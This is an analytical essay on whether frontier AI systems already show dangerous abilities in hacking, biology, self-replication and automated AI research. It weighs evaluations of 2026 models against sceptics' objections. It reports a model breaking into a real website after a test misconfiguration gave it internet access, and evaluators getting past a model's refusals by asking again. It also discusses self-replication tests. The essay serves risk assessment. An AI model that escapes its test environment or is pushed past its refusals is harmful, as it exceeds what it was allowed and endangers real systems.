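Hacking provides the best evidence that dangerous abilities already exist. Besides AISI's result on Zero Energy, this evidence includes Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% in each group. According to Epoch AI, even GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real-world targets during these challenges.

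Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, which Irregular calls elite. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. Irregular's results don't establish that Astra can do this. Zero Energy is better evidence for the framework's other route to Critical, which concerns new attack strategies carried out from start to finish.

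Sceptics reply that the public can't use these models without safeguards. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would also have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace anyone monitoring it. These are good reasons to expect less harm than the raw scores suggest. But a thief who copied the model wouldn't face the safeguards, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't face them either.

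So safeguards have no bearing on whether engineers can build such a system. That is true almost by definition, so the second premise establishes little by itself. If a model does something with its safeguards off, engineers can build a system that does it, but somebody still has to demonstrate that a model has the ability. No published trial has done so in hands-on biology. Participants in Active Site's trial used models with the filters off, and the models had no significant effect on whether they finished the core tasks.

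### How quickly open-weight models follow

Safeguards on a closed model protect people only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Those released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

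AISI gave two leading open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. It then looked for the closed models that had done about as well.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
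| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI is less confident in the comparison on its cyber ranges, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. But the ranges are closer to a real attack, so seven months is probably the better estimate for claims about whole attacks, though a less certain one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times, so refusals hardly affected the results.

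The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it kept getting stuck at the same step.

It is less clear that open-weight models will match the newest closed ones as quickly. AISI warns that it can't predict from its result whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag held, an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI and its US counterpart have since tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the Chrome browser's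 V8 engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels.

A wide margin in ability is compatible with a short lag in time. If abilities double every $D$ months, a model that is $L$ months behind is weaker by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by six months and abilities double every four months, the best closed models are about 2.8 times as capable. If the leading models' abilities doubled every two months instead, the same lag would make them 8 times as capable. Despite this wider gap, defenders would still have only six months to prepare for any given level of ability before open-weight models reached it.

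The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, may explain Kimi K3's results. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, restricting access to the strongest closed models might lengthen their lag. But rival closed developers can catch up even faster. Defenders expected a head start when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, but within weeks Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

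If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the NCSC based his forecast of 2027 on a similar lag of 4 to 6 months. This is a reasonable extrapolation for hacking, but AISI says its result doesn't apply to other abilities. The lag also concerns how widely an ability spreads, so it gives no reason to believe in the ability to someone who doubts that it exists.

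### Floors that never become ceilings

Better elicitation has often raised scores, and AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its methods to them.

People can use the premise that a failed test shows only a lower bound on capability to dismiss any negative result. If every failure is read this way, no test could count against feasibility, and tests would also give it little support. The premise is useful only with an estimate of how much further elicitation could improve performance, which seems to be a lot for long hacking tasks and less for gpt-oss in biology.

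### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how soon models will pass particular tests. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that a model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect a model to do so before 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already had.

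FRI's 2026 study *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

People who build the tests have been little better at predicting progress. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget. cursdeguvernare.ro reports that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

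Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, describes a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Forum argues that recent models fit long-term trends and don't represent a sudden jump. Progress could follow those trends and still surprise many people, since those who expect steady annual gains will keep underestimating exponential growth.

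Forecasters underestimated how well o3 would do on a written test, but before Active Site's laboratory trial, they greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks, especially with the help of similar models. The trial's results also cast doubt on the 1.5% estimate in FRI's survey, because that estimate is based on the assumption that a model able to pass the virology test would make an epidemic much more likely.

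The underestimates aren't independent, because most come from the same few years and share a cause: models improved faster than people were used to. They justify expecting new abilities sooner and allowing for more uncertainty, but they don't establish that any particular system is possible or that the trend will last. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down, but evidence of a slowdown would probably appear only after it had begun.

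### Simulated targets and real ones

The sceptics' best argument about hacking is that the tests leave out human defenders. As of July, AISI did not penalise models on its ranges even for setting off an alert. The Zero Energy range also had no cloud services, which AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, called unusual for a company today.

In a simulation, an agent can make many noisy mistakes without consequences. Suppose that on a real network each noisy action had a 1% chance of alerting the security team, which would then shut the agent out. An agent would go unnoticed about 37% of the time if it took 100 such actions, and less than 1% of the time if it took 500. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a model that succeeds in every run of an unmonitored test could almost always fail against a company that monitors its network.

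In reply, people point to the real systems that models have broken into. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached a real company's servers. Irregular reported a smaller accident to OpenAI on 29 July, which occurred during one of its tests of OpenAI's models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI stresses that this involved no sophisticated escape and no previously unknown flaw. The case is some evidence that models can sometimes break into real targets, but it reveals very little about other targets because it involved only one, chosen by accident, whose defences are unknown.

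Attackers who will accept any victim can also avoid good security teams by choosing easier targets. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* covers the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. The lack of defenders is therefore a strong objection to claims about well-protected organisations but a weak one to claims about the many companies with little security monitoring.

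### Materials and hands-on skill

In biology, the case against feasibility rests mostly on physical obstacles. CSIS points out that AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but can't replace the biological materials and physical experiments that making a pathogen would require. Hacking has no comparable obstacle because it takes place entirely on computers.

However, these obstacles protect mainly against novices, since well-equipped laboratories already have the materials and skill. CSIS cites a similar argument about nuclear weapons from a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who think AI may lower the technical barriers for states that already have scientists and nuclear facilities.

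Some of the obstacles also depend on policy. In 2023 the US health department released a framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, one of the points where a digital design becomes a physical product. An update was due in August 2025, but CSIS found it still unfinished a year later. Sceptics who rely on physical barriers are therefore partly relying on companies and governments to maintain them.

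On balance, the sceptics have the stronger case about novices using mid-2025 models. Nobody has published a trial that would settle the question for 2026 models, and the sceptics' case is much weaker for experts.

### Success at half of tasks

On CyScenarioBench, which Irregular uses to test whole attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system that works half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once", but a model could do that while failing most of its attempts.

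A criminal who can attack 1,000 companies will tolerate a 30% success rate, while a spy who gets only one attempt at a particular ministry's files probably won't. In a long research project, an agent that can't recognise its own errors will carry them into every later step.

This objection is partly out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so unreliability is no longer a good reason to doubt what it can do on that network. Its results on other networks may be less consistent. Performance can vary unexpectedly. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of Irregular's hard challenges than of its medium ones.

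### The small number of large harms

One argument against feasibility today is that dangerous AI systems might be expected to have caused more damage by now. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses.

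That year ended before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the figures don't cover the newest models. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes attackers who connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that the models can plan steps, examine the results and adapt. Even in these cases, the NCSC says, the weaknesses were old and the tools didn't let attackers do anything that ordinary criminals couldn't already do. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

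Ministers have been quicker to see a turning point. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. The government hasn't identified the tools or finished its investigation. Benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. The Jakarta Post also lists AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, but nobody has published evidence that these would have failed without AI.

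The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the newest models, if dangerous, would cause an unmistakable disaster with a probability of 20% a year. The chance of seeing none in the first three months would be

$$0.8^{1/4} \approx 0.95.$$

If harmless models would certainly cause no incidents, three months without an incident should lower a 50% belief in the danger only to about 49%. Ten years without one would lower it to about 10%, provided that defences and attackers' aims stayed the same.

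Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that AI hasn't changed the nature of cyberattacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Those increases could still do a lot of damage. If an attempt costs a tenth as much, a gang with the same budget can attack ten times as many companies without using any new techniques.

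### Developers' incentives

Some of the most dramatic evidence comes from developers, who may benefit from making their products sound powerful. A sceptic can reasonably discount Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research and development until outsiders have checked it.

This objection doesn't rule out the main evidence on hacking, because AISI ran the Zero Energy tests and doesn't sell the models. A government institute might also benefit from alarming results, since they make its work seem necessary. But AISI published results that contradicted its own forecast and disclosed a mistake in its own network. It has also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, so other researchers can check those results without a developer's permission. The objection has less force for hacking, where there is a good deal of independent evidence, than for AI research, where there is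 much less.

### Whether current architectures have limits

Some sceptics think that present methods will stop short of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. One of his arguments, which he has made since 2023, is that a model that writes one token at a time accumulates errors. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

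$$(1-e)^n.$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If the model had written only 1% of these and read the rest, and one written token in 100,000 had caused a fatal error, it would have succeeded about once in 1,500 runs. It succeeded in all 12. The argument's mathematics is right, but its assumption that errors are irreversible is wrong for agents that can test their work and try something else. The argument is no longer a good reason to doubt that AI systems can hack autonomously for long periods, though LeCun could still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence.

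The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2025 essay, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, that neural networks generalise well to problems like those in their training data but tend to break down outside that range. Zero Energy counts against a strong version of this view, because the network was new and the models built their own tools. Marcus could answer that the individual techniques resembled ones in the training data. The question is hard to settle without an agreed measure of how different a problem has to be to fall outside that range.

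In September 2026 Marcus also disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. He may well be right, but a system doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous; a program that could only break into hospitals' computer systems would still be dangerous. The argument about architecture matters most for automated AI research, where agents have failed at the kind of open-ended judgement that LeCun and Marcus expect them to lack.

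### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse the invention of a method with its use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly slow pace because organisations have to redesign their work, satisfy regulators and learn where the technology fails. They also expect defenders to benefit from AI, and think most protection against misuse should come from outside the model. For example, an email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

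Kapoor's work in 2026 supports part of this view, since the agents in his team's shadow evaluations managed the engineering but not the research.

Their argument is about effects, so it is compatible with all the test results on capability. It applies less well to criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a procurement process. The rise in attacks since September suggests that some attackers adopt new tools within months.

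Slow institutions can increase the danger. Haigh advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that nobody can monitor, but many will take much longer for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Some defenders move quickly. CSIS reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But a technology company is hardly typical, and the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence while those with old systems and little money fall behind.

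### Where each claim stands

The case for feasibility depends mainly on the premise that existing systems already show dangerous abilities. This premise is well supported for hacking, so the remaining dispute there is mostly about defenders. In biology, the dispute is about whether better advice overcomes physical obstacles, and in AI research it is about whether agents can acquire judgement through more of the same training. For self-replication, testers have measured the steps separately but apparently haven't published a realistic test of the whole sequence.

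In the table, "supported" means the public evidence should persuade a fair-minded sceptic. "Contested" means serious evidence or informed opinion exists on both sides. "Unsupported" means the public evidence doesn't establish the claim, though it may still be true. The latent and projected claims describe harder tasks than the demonstrated ones.

| Domain | Claim | Status | Observation that would change the entry |
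|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Demonstrated: with safeguards off, an existing model takes over a hardened simulated network that nobody is watching | Supported | The same models fail most runs from inside the network once AISI has fixed the router |
| Cyber attack | Latent: with better tools, an existing model can break into many ordinary companies from outside | Contested | Results of authorised attacks on a random sample of real company networks |
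| Cyber attack | Projected: known methods are enough for a system that usually defeats a skilled security team | Contested | A model wins most runs on a range with such a team responding |
| Biological weapons | Demonstrated: an existing model makes novices more likely to complete the laboratory work | Unsupported | A large trial of 2026 models finds a clear difference |
| Biological weapons | Latent: a retrained existing model would let novices produce a known pathogen | Contested | Novices using such a model complete a harmless proxy for the whole process much more often than a comparison group |
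| Biological weapons | Projected: known methods are enough for a system that replaces the scarce experts in a novel weapons project | Contested | Teams using AI match teams with such experts on a difficult, harmless project, from design to working product |
| Self-replication | Demonstrated: an existing system completes every step under realistic conditions | Unsupported | One complete success, without human help, on an isolated network with realistic security |
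| Self-replication | Latent: an existing model with a better scaffold could copy itself and keep the copies running | Contested | A high success rate on the weakest step after thorough elicitation |
| Self-replication | Projected: known methods are enough for a system that spreads faster than defenders can remove it | Unsupported | The number of copies keeps growing in a test with active defenders |
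| Automated AI research | Demonstrated: existing agents do much of the engineering under human direction | Supported | Outside checks on a random sample of tasks find that people did most of the work |
| Automated AI research | Latent: existing models with better scaffolds can produce open-ended research that experts accept | Unsupported | Experts accept most of the papers in a large set of shadow evaluations |
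| Automated AI research | Projected: known methods are enough for a system that develops its successor without people | Contested | The best models of late 2027 still fail nearly all of 40 varied research projects |
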